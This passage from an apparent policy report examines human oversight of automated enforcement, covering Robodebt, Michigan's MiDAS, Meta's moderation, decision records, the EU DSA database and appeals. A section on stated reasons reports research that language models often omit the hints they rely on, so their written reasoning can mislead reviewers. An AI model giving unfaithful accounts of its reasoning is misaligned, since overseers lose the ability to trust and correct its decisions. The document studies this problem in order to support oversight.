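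In the hiring and lending experiment, the professionals stated their general preferences before they saw any applicants, and the AI's advice still swayed them. They didn't judge each pair of applicants before seeing the advice, so the result is little evidence against that remedy. It does suggest that stating general preferences is no substitute for deciding each case first.

This method saves the analyst no time, because she does all the work herself. Mitchell and her co-authors also note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. The method makes sense for account suspensions and for a random sample of smaller cases, but not for hundreds of shell commands a day.

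Working unaided should also help reviewers keep their skills, and the three researchers recommend regular practice without AI. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that such practice is enough. In the second period, its doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI, far more practice than most employers would pay for, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If busier clinics caused the fall, practice may still work well.

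### Limits on workload

Sending more cases to human reviewers can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers 500. The second system's routine cases use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. The paper models this effect but doesn't measure it in people, so an employer can't determine from it where to limit referrals.

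Anthropic's data suggest that 50 requests in a session may be too many. Shorter sessions, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks are cheap, and they work even when the reviewer doesn't realise her attention has slipped. Employers can also remove targets that reward her for clearing cases quickly. But even early in a session, testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. Limiting workload can keep a good reviewer from getting worse over the day, but it won't help much if she can't tell from the request what she is approving.

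## What happened when automated systems imposed penalties

Even reviewers who miss most errors stop a few. Welfare agencies in Australia and Michigan removed that check and let software send demands for money to people who had claimed benefits. Both systems worked much like a fixed response table. The moderation software on Facebook and Instagram is closer to a bounded menu, because it can remove a post, show it to fewer people or pass it to a reviewer.

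### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), software took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over a set period, and compared the fortnightly average with what she had reported at the time. If the figures didn't match, she had to explain the gap. If she didn't, the government decided she owed a debt, and could take the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

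Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$13,000 of earnings averages A$500 a fortnight over the year, so the software counts A$500 of unreported income in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that she was overpaid A$200 a fortnight and owes A$2,600, when she actually owes nothing.

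In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved an earlier settlement over benefit debts calculated from averaged tax data. The court declared a debt invalid if the government had relied only on this data, with no evidence that the person earned a steady income. Justice Murphy said that senior officials and ministers should have seen the problem with averaging, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

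Australia's Robodebt scheme changed who checked the results when benefit records were matched with tax data, a practice that already existed. Compliance officers had previously investigated discrepancies and contacted the people involved. The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* reports that a Senate inquiry found the department had largely passed this checking to the recipients. The online version of the scheme, which began in July 2016, had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", according to the Royal Commission that later investigated it, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

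The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. That is an average of roughly A$4,070 claimed and A$1,970 recovered per person. An ordinary error rate doesn't describe this failure well, because every debt that rested on averaging alone lacked a legal basis, even when the person really had received too much. The totals don't show how many people had been overpaid.

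### Why the warnings did not stop Robodebt

The scheme expanded in stages. Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, lists a pilot in early 2015 and a manual process before the online one. By the weeks before Christmas 2016, a limited release had grown to more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. At that rate, each month's delay in stopping the scheme meant about 80,000 more notices.

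Robodebt might well have passed a stage gate based on how often staff corrected the software. Staff who accept averaging will get the same answer as the software, so they will rarely correct it, however many of the debts are unlawful. A check by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had a similar limit. In a paper on the online system, the Ombudsman was satisfied that the department had not changed its method of calculating debts. That was a reasonable test of whether the software did what staff had done before, but it could not show that the method was lawful.

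Tribunals rejected averaging as a legal basis for a debt in numerous cases, and the government also had legal advice against it, but the scheme continued. In the 2026 judgment, Justice Beach said that the lack of a legal basis "certainly became clear by 2017", about two and a half years before the government ended the scheme in November 2019. The class action began that same month.

The court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. In June 2026 it replaced that settlement with one that adds A$475 million in compensation, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). Some of the harm cannot be undone. Justice Beach referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness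 after such a death.

A related practice called income apportionment suggests that people would also have misapplied the law if they had handled each case. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) describes how the department used people's own payslips but still attributed earnings to days and fortnights in which they hadn't worked. The department stopped doing this in 2020, and the ombudsman found the method unlawful in 2023. Looking at individual documents did not correct a mistaken reading of the law. Automation made the mistake in Robodebt much more damaging because it let the government apply the rule cheaply to hundreds of thousands of people.

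Robodebt's main failure was in the rule it applied, not in anyone's discretion over penalties. Letting the software choose among several responses would not have fixed this either. It could have offered one person instalments and sent another a reminder, but both would still have received a demand without a legal basis.

A smaller part of the scheme shows a weakness of automatic penalties, which is that an exception in a response table is of little use to people who don't know they have to ask for it. The department added a recovery fee to debts unless the person gave a reasonable excuse. Gizmodo Australia reported the ombudsman's concern that some people had never received the first letter or didn't realise that an excuse would affect the fee. At the ombudsman's request, the department stopped applying the fee automatically.

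Robodebt therefore supports using a fixed table only if lawyers independent of the programme check its rules first and a successful legal challenge can suspend a rule for everyone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that officials identify tribunal cases raising significant legal questions and bring them to senior staff. With these safeguards, the first few successful challenges could have protected everyone affected later.

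### How MiDAS accused people of fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that decided who qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. A state department said the system was designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

The state's auditor general found that MiDAS had approved and paid benefits, then reversed its own approvals, which led to fraud charges and demands for repayment. One apparent cause, according to records obtained by the Detroit Free Press, was a fault in importing data that meant MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed (Government Technology, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*).

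Innocent people received fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In these accounts, the key decision was whether the claimant had committed fraud, because the fine and the demand for repayment followed from it. None of the accounts describes software choosing between a milder and a harsher penalty.

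MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Several error rates have circulated since, and they measure different things:

| Cases | Result |
|---|---|
| Fraud findings made by the computer, in a state review published in December 2016 | 93% wrong |
| Findings that people appealed | Fraud not upheld in 92% |
| Cases from 2013–2015 that the agency reviewed in early 2017 | 47.5% reversed |

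The Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93% applies only to determinations the computer made between October 2013 and early August 2015. The appeals figure, from Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), is a poor guide to the determinations as a whole because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The lowest figure, from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers the cases staff had reviewed by then from a batch of about 28,000.

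The first review found at least 20,000 people falsely accused. If the agency then reversed 47.5% of the second batch, that would add about 13,300 cases, and about six in ten of the flagged cases would have been wrong. That share is lower than the headline figure but still far too high for a system that imposed fines by itself.

The people affected had trouble correcting these mistakes. The auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give many of them proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. An advocate for claimants helped expose the problem and later ran the agency, according to Bridge Michigan. In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the findings. It expected to finish reviewing the old cases in July 2017, so someone accused in the first weeks could have waited nearly four years for a review. At the end of 2023 the agency was still planning to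 replace the computer system, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

### What a menu would have changed in Michigan

Michigan's MiDAS system got the facts wrong, and its response was too severe for such weak evidence. The law against benefit fraud was not the problem. With an error rate of 93%, MiDAS accused about 13 innocent people for every guilty one. The same bad data would have caused far less harm if the system could only have asked claimants for information or referred cases to an employee.

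That supports limiting the severity of penalties more than it supports letting software choose among them. Software with the option to impose fines might have imposed them just as often, because if it can't detect that its data is incomplete, it may assign a high probability to a false accusation. The MiDAS case supports giving software a limited set of options, from which people have removed every penalty that depends on proving fraud.

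It is also a reason to be wary of software that revises its own penalties. The agency's contingent fund, which came mostly from fines in fraud cases, grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. A component designed to recover as much money as possible would have counted that growth as success, including the money paid by innocent people, and might have raised the fines.

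### How Meta routes a post

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that an AI model predicts whether a post breaks a particular rule, and a separate enforcement system decides whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. In 2020 the company extended its automation-first approach from spam to all types of violation, and posts that were extremely likely to be violations were removed automatically, according to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020). Severity and the speed at which a post is spreading also affect which posts reach reviewers.

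A threshold sets how certain the system must be before it acts. If a model accurately scores 1,000 posts as 85% likely to break the rules and another 1,000 as 97% likely, removing everything above 80% would take down 1,820 posts that break the rules and 180 that don't. Raising the threshold to 95% would cut the wrongful removals to 30, but it would leave up 850 posts that break the rules unless reviewers or demotion deal with them.

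According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the company tests new tools in shadow mode before a full launch, and reviewers check the results on both current and old posts. After launch, it monitors the numbers of actions, appeals and successful appeals. If an AI tool's figures look abnormal, engineers may have people check a sample of its recent decisions, or withdraw the tool if it is clearly broken.

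This safeguard depends on someone acting on the appeals. Meta added a political cartoon of Colombian police to its bank of banned images, so its software removed every matching copy. According to The Verge Today, 215 people appealed and 98% of them won. The cartoon stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, took up the case. Like the Australian tribunal rulings, the successful appeals corrected individual decisions but left the rule behind them in place.

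### Why Meta narrowed automated removal

In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts and other items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. In January 2025 it said it would concentrate its automatic searches on illegal content and severe violations. For less severe violations, it would rely more on users to report a problem first. It said it wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes.

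In the United States, Meta took automated systems that made too many mistakes offline while it worked on them, gave other classifiers more information, raised the confidence needed for removal, and sometimes required several layers of review (*Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, 2025). It reported that mistakes had halved by the end of March, and by August it put the reduction at more than 75% (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, 2025).

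Social Media Today objected that a company will make fewer mistakes if it removes much less. For example, if a platform makes 1,000 removals and 15% are wrong, it makes 150 mistakes. If it then makes only 420 removals and 9% are wrong, it makes about 38 mistakes, three-quarters fewer, but its correct removals also fall from 850 to 382. The share of removals that are correct, which Meta calls precision, is therefore a better measure of accuracy than the number of mistakes.

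Meta began to publish worldwide precision in December 2025. In the third quarter of that year, it was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). This is an improvement on the estimate for December 2024, though possibly a small one. Meta mistakenly removed fewer than one in 1,000 posts in the third quarter of 2025, but that still meant more than 52 million wrongful removals on the two platforms, or over half a million a day, by the counts reported in Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

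Precision takes no account of harmful posts that stay up. For those, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks a rule. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, the estimates have changed a great deal:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
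| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Prevalence in mid-2026 was about three times its level before the change. Meta attributes only a small part of the increase to weaker enforcement, and a change in how reviewers label posts makes the earlier and later figures hard to compare. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose much less, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025. The higher thresholds probably let through some additional harmful content, but these figures can't show how much.

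Raising the thresholds also didn't protect users from sudden faults. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

### What users got back

European law requires Meta to publish more detail. In the first half of 2025, it removed 23.8 million posts and other items from Facebook in the EU, 81% of them automatically. It received 2.25 million complaints about removals and restored 786,034 items, about 35 for every 100 complaints. Both figures vary widely by type of rule:

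| Reason for removal | Share removed automatically | Items restored per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55 |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16 |

Meta leaves more of the decisions about bullying and threats to people, presumably because they depend on context, and complaints about those decisions succeed less often. People may make fewer mistakes than the software, or reviewers may easily see that a photograph isn't pornographic but tend to defer to a colleague's judgement about an insult. The success rates are inexact because some restored items relate to complaints from earlier periods.

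Meta's own indicator is the automation overturn rate, the share of automated actions that it later reverses. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, down from 7.47% in 2024, according to PPC Land's *1,000 Meta staff process 61.4M content actions under EU's Digital Services Act*. For posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. Meta cautions that some reversals don't correct errors and some errors are never reversed. The second problem seems substantial, since Meta's precision figures imply that about one removal in ten is wrong. When users don't appeal wrongful removals, the overturn rate makes the software look more accurate than it is.

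Appeals on these platforms are at least quick. Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from people whose content or accounts it had restricted, while people in Michigan and Australia waited years. Because appeals are fast and the platforms operate at such scale, users get many decisions reversed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that companies reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years across all online platforms in the EU.

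Facebook leaves even its most severe penalty, closing an account, almost entirely to software. It closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in those six months, 97% of them automatically. Most closures came under its "account integrity" rules, which cover fake accounts, and many of those accounts probably had no real owner to harm. But people complained about 3.8 million closures, and Meta restored 861,537 accounts. The owners of the restored accounts had no access to anything on Facebook while they waited. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, Facebook would have closed accounts only in the few cases where milder penalties had failed.

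Meta's record supports a bounded menu of actions more than either of the other arrangements. Its software can demote a doubtful post or send it to human review, as well as remove it or leave it alone, and people could make the whole system more cautious by changing the thresholds. The account closures suggest that the menu needs a firmer limit. If an account shows signs of belonging to a real person, the software could restrict it briefly and leave permanent closure to staff.

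### Finding a violation and choosing the penalty

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which a new model takes over only after it has consistently outperformed the existing systems in tests. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the AI found more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People will still write the rules and make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account.

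These tests compare how well AI and people detect violations, but not the penalties each would choose. A model that is excellent at detecting violations could still be poor at choosing penalties. For instance, it might recognise every scam correctly but close the account of a teenager who had unknowingly shared one.

To test how a model chooses penalties, researchers would give it and experienced reviewers the same confirmed violations and the same list of penalties, then compare how severe and how consistent their choices are. Comparing only average severity can mislead, because a model could match the reviewers' average while choosing whom to suspend at random. If both suspend 10% of users but the model picks its 10% at random each time, only 1% of users would be suspended in both of two runs. Researchers should therefore repeat each case, and also vary details that should not affect the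 penalty, such as the user's name or language. They would also need several people to judge each case, to see how often reviewers agree with one another.

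## Can overseers reconstruct and reverse a component's choice?

Suppose the bank lets a component choose from a bounded menu, and the component delays the £2,400 payment by four hours. The customer complains the next morning. To answer her, the bank has to find out what information the component had about the payment, what else it could have done and why it chose a delay. Without a record of this, the bank can't tell whether the component made a mistake and, if so, whether it will make the same one again.

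Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that organisations should make such processes reviewable. Reviewability means that the records of a process let an outsider reconstruct, judge and correct what happened. The records have to start before the system exists and continue after it has affected somebody:

- **Commissioning:** why the organisation wanted the system, what risks it expected and what it bought from suppliers.
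- **Model building:** where the data came from, and how engineers prepared it, trained the model and tested it.
- **Decision-making:** what went into each decision, what came out, what staff did with the output and what happened to the person afterwards.
- **Investigation:** what auditors found, and what the organisation disclosed to whom.

Cobbe and colleagues took this approach from English administrative law, which courts use to review officials' decisions. A court generally examines how an official made a decision, not whether she reached the right answer. It checks whether she considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, got her facts right, avoided any appearance of bias and made the decision herself. A reviewer can check much the same things about software without understanding how its model works. To find out whether the bank's detector relies on something irrelevant, the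 reviewer can start with the inputs engineers selected, the data they trained it on and the facts it received about this customer.

Most research on making algorithms accountable has tried to explain the model. Cobbe and colleagues think explanations can help, but that problems often begin in a system's purpose or the assumptions behind it. Robodebt's income averaging, for example, was easy to explain. The fault lay in the decision to use it, which an investigator would have found in the commissioning records.

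The records also have to show what people did, since practice often departs from the manual. Some companies hide this information, and in others nobody thinks to record it.

### Why a component's stated reason may mislead

A component built on a language model can write a fluent reason for every choice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer, can persuade readers without reflecting how the model reached that answer. A faithful explanation would identify every factor that affected the answer and correctly describe how those factors combined.

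Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful to its reasoning by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research in which faithfulness depended on the model and the task, and reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models. The figure from the 2025 study therefore won't hold for every component, and a bank would have to test its own component on its own cases.

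*Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes one such test. Researchers change the factor that a model called decisive and see whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. Suppose the component writes that it delayed the payment because the payee's account was a day old. Engineers can change the account's age to five years, change nothing else, and run the same version 20 times, because a language model's answers can vary. If it still delays the payment nearly every time, the account's age wasn't decisive. The component may still have considered the age, since the size of the payment might have been enough by itself to cause the delay. Engineers should therefore also change the other factors, separately and in pairs.

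A component that chooses by comparing expected costs is much easier to review, because anyone with the figures can repeat the calculation. The bank could still use a language model to supply facts about the customer's situation, and leave the comparison to ordinary software. A reviewer could then see whether a wrong fact had changed the result.

### The record of one choice

The bank's record for the delayed payment might look like this. It uses the earlier figures for a delay, which stops 80% of fraud and costs an innocent customer £10, and assumes that a warning stops 30% and costs her nothing.

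| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | £2,400 to a new payee; 42% estimated chance of fraud; the account facts behind that estimate |
| Rule | Payment rule 12, version 3: respond to any estimate above 30% |
| Responses available | Warn, or delay for up to four hours; the analysts' queue was full, so the component could not refer the case |
| Response chosen, and why | Four-hour delay; expected cost of £207, against £706 for a warning |
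| System version | Detector 8.1, with the cost table of 3 November |
| Who authorised this autonomy | Head of fraud operations, on 1 October, for payments up to £5,000 |
| How to undo it | Any analyst can release the payment; the hold ends automatically at 18:40; the detector's flag also went to the credit team |

The entry on available responses is easy to leave out. Without it, a reviewer might blame the component for not consulting a person when the cause was a shortage of analysts. Engineers can use the version to rerun the decision, and the authorisation shows which manager is responsible for letting software act first. The last entry has to cover everywhere the decision went. If an analyst releases the payment but the credit team still has the flag, the customer may be refused a loan next month.

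In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) derives a longer list of ten questions from what a reader should be able to do with a record: explain the decision, know its limits, repeat it and challenge it. Two of these questions would improve the bank's version. One is what the decision does not establish. If the record states plainly that a hold is not a finding of fraud, the credit team is less likely to treat it as one. The other is what must stay true for the decision to stand. If the detector relied on a police warning about the payee and the police withdraw it, the bank should lift the hold.

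Brandes also wants the organisation to write the record when it makes the decision. American courts judge a government agency on the reasons it gave when it acted, and they distrust reasons it adds later. If the agency could keep changing its reasons, people challenging a decision would have to keep changing their arguments.

A complete record may still be false. Brandes tested this with invented records in a standard format. One record passed the basic check even though all 19 fields that should have explained the decision were blank. Stricter checks rejected it, but they accepted a record that reported a split vote as unanimous. Only a comparison with a log that the decision-maker didn't control could have revealed the false report. The checks also accepted an honest record of a misapplied rule, though a careful reader could find that mistake by reapplying the rule. Since Brandes designed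 these examples, they can't show how often real records are false.

### What the law asks organisations to record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Developers and the organisations using the systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists what logs must at least record, including when each use began and ended, which database the system searched and who verified the match. It is less specific about other systems, so a developer might comply without logging which other responses the system could have chosen.

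Like the Act's oversight duties, the logging duty won't apply to listed uses such as credit scoring until December 2027, and it may not cover the bank's fraud detector. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but a log of technical events may not contain enough information to write that explanation.

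The ombudsman for the Australian state of New South Wales, who oversees its public agencies, starts from what the affected person should receive. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems*, meaningful reasons should include:

- that automation was involved
- how far the agency used it
- what information the system processes
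- the date and version of the technology
- how the technology works, in lay terms

Agencies must also meet the usual requirements for giving reasons. The ombudsman advises them to plan early in a project how to provide all this. That is sensible because an agency that never saved the version number can't add it after someone complains.

The list is useful for explaining that software made a decision, but it doesn't cover why the agency chose one penalty over another. An agency whose software can choose between a reminder and a fine would need to add that.

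### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The EU has tried to collect records of platforms' enforcement decisions on a huge scale. Under its Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts someone's post or account must send that person a statement of reasons. Online platforms must also submit these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database opened in September 2023 for the largest platforms, and smaller ones had to start submitting in February 2024. Earlier transparency reports mostly gave totals for periods of six months or more, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) notes, so outsiders could learn little about individual decisions.

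In an overview, the European Commission counted about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months. According to Brandes, the database listed more than 4.7 billion by 16 November 2026.

The European Commission's *API and Schema* requires a platform to report at least one restriction on visibility, payments, use of the service or the account. The options distinguish removing a post from demoting it, labelling it or limiting who can interact with it. The platform must also state whether software detected the content, and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

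| Entry in the bank's record | What the database asks for |
|---|---|
| Evidence | A description of the facts, without the post itself |
| Rule | The law or contract term, and why the content breaks it |
| Responses available | Nothing |
| Response chosen, and why | The restriction, but not why the platform chose that one |
| System version | Nothing |
| Who authorised this autonomy | Only the degree of automation |
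| How to undo it | An end date, if there is one, but no route of appeal |

A platform could add some of the missing information in free text, and it must tell the affected user how to appeal. But if a platform closes one account and only removes a post from another, a researcher can't tell from the fields whether the platform's software considered a milder penalty for the first account. The database is therefore much better for studying which penalties platforms impose than for judging how they choose them.

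Platforms often put very little in the fields. Brandes examined one statement from each of 25 platforms and found that 18 of them gave no free-text explanation of why the particular item broke the rule. None named a route of appeal. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. A better statement explained that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use. The sample is tiny and mostly from a single day, and a language model graded it before Brandes checked the grades.

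The categories add to the vagueness. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate that over 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms rather than a law. The database has a catch-all category for other breaches of those terms. Its subheadings include nudity and prohibited goods, and much of what it covers also falls under other categories. Because any banned product also breaches the terms that ban it, a platform can choose the vague category without saying anything untrue.

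### Where the records contradict each other

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, checked 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days against the platforms' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, and X had the most. X submitted about 466,000 statements for a period in which it reported more than two million moderation actions, according to a summary of the study by Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*.

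The Commission then introduced standard templates for the platforms' reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first of these reports with 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. The two sources should roughly agree on how often platforms acted on their own initiative to enforce their own terms:

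| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

Platforms may differ in how they count actions or interpret the instructions, so the comparison can't show which figure is right. But a reader who relied on the database alone would think YouTube had taken fewer than one in 100 of the actions it reported elsewhere.

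The data on automation are no more reliable. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their own reports but labelled no statements as fully automated. X labelled nearly all its decisions as not automated, yet made almost all of them on the day the content appeared, and the researchers find this combination implausible. The Commission's overview describes 43% of decisions as fully automated, but that figure depends on how each platform interprets the term, so it isn't a reliable way to tell whether a platform has raised its software's autonomy.

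Some statements also arrived late. The median delay was about 18 days for TikTok and 31 days for X, although the law requires platforms to submit them "without undue delay".

Even so, the database has let outsiders discover these problems. Because it consists of the platforms' own accounts, researchers can't detect an action that a platform leaves out of both sources, but an auditor with access to the platform's internal logs could.

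### Which records should people read?

Nobody can read every record, so overseers have to choose a sample. Suppose the bank's software takes 10,000 enforcement actions a week, 20 of which are serious errors, and staff review a random 2%. Each error has a 98% chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all 20 escape is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

The 200 reviews therefore have only a 33% chance of including even one serious error. If reviewers notice a quarter of the errors they see, the chance of finding one falls to about 10%.

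The bank would do better to sample severe actions separately. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 actions are account restrictions, and all 20 serious errors are among them:

| Weekly sample | Chance of including a serious error |
|---|---|
| 200 of all 10,000 actions | 33% |
| 50 of the 400 restrictions | 94% |
| 100 of the 400 restrictions | 99.7% |

A sample of 50 restrictions, a quarter of the original workload, is nearly three times as likely to include a serious error as the original 200 reviews. The bank can use the other 150 reviews to check milder actions, in case some do more harm than expected. For example, a four-hour delay can be serious if it makes someone miss the deadline for buying a house.

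To estimate the overall error rate, the bank should then calculate a rate for each group and weight it by the group's share of all actions. Suppose 5% of restrictions and 1% of milder actions are wrong, and the overall error rate is about 1.2%. A sample of 50 restrictions and 150 milder actions would contain about four errors, or 2%, because restrictions make up a larger share of the sample than of all actions.

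A sample of actions also omits cases where the software should have acted but didn't. The NSW Ombudsman recommends reviewing both mistaken actions and mistaken failures to act, and regularly setting aside a random sample of cases for people to decide independently of the system. The bank could do this with payments its detector considered harmless as well as those it flagged. Comparing the detector's decisions with those of experienced analysts would show whether it was consistently harsher, and any disagreement would give the bank a reason to open the full record.

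### Objections to detailed records

Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information in records can hide what matters as effectively as too little. They want organisations to record what a particular reviewer will need, in a form she can understand. Storage is a smaller problem for a bank. At 20 kilobytes each, records of 10,000 actions a week would take up about 10 gigabytes a year. The bank could store each rule, menu and cost table once and have the records refer to the right version. It could also keep full records for account restrictions and shorter ones for warnings.

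Privacy is harder to protect. The customer's record would show whom she pays and perhaps why, which could interest the police or a thief. The bank can restrict access, log who opens each file and delete what it no longer needs. The EU gives the public less information than the user receives, but this makes public scrutiny harder. Papaevangelou and Votta found no links from statements to the posts concerned and no data on the posts' language, so outsiders can't judge whether a decision was right. Confidential access for auditors and appeal bodies would solve much of that problem. Deleting records early can also prevent review. Some people whom Michigan's MiDAS system accused of fraud might have waited nearly four years for a review, and a bank that kept its logs for only six months would have nothing left to examine after such a wait.

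People may also write records to satisfy an auditor. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. According to Brandes's summary, most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records, and in one account staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. A log that staff can't edit would make this much harder, especially if another department or an outside company holds it. Staff could still enter false information, so auditors should also compare some records with the original payments and messages.

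A bank might also keep good records that nobody reads. Scheduled samples give someone a reason to read them, and software can help find the useless ones. Brandes compared example records for five fields and found identical wording throughout the sections on how to challenge a decision, though each record looked acceptable alone. If 3,000 delayed payments are all recorded with the same sentence as the reason, a manager can see at once that the reason field isn't useful.

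### Appeal and reversal

A good record is of little help to the customer unless someone can use it to change the outcome. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes answerability, which a record can provide, from accountability, which also requires a consequence such as a correction or a sanction. Appeals are a practical test of whether a platform or bank has both.

Platforms reverse many of the decisions that users appeal. According to the European Commission, they reversed almost 50 million decisions in the EU over two years, 30% of those appealed through the platforms' own procedures. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, approved 42% of users' appeals in the second half of 2025, or 47% excluding duplicates.

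These reversal rates are hard to interpret. A high rate may mean that a platform makes poor decisions or that it reviews complaints generously. A low rate may mean that its software is accurate or that reviewers approve whatever the software did. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, argues that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate, and that platforms should also publish precision and recall. Recall is the share of violating posts that the platform found.

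Review by an outside body is a stronger test. The EU lets users take disputes with platforms to independent settlement bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. People who take a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than most, so the platforms' error rate across all removals is probably lower.

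But outside reviewers need the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, a settlement body in Dublin, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, as Courthouse News reported. The centre complains in its *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026) that platforms often fail to send it the disputed content. In those cases it decides for the user by default, without judging whether the post broke a rule. Users find this frustrating, and the platform learns nothing about its software. Settlement bodies also can't bind a platform, so a user may win without getting her post back.

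The bank could test its procedure before customers have to rely on it. Each month, an analyst who had no part in the decisions could take 20 account restrictions and try to explain each one from its record alone. She would then reverse them in a test copy of the bank's systems and look for anything left behind, such as a flag in the credit team's files. If she can explain only 12 of the 20, the records need more detail. The bank should also time the process, because a four-hour hold will end before a five-hour appeal does.

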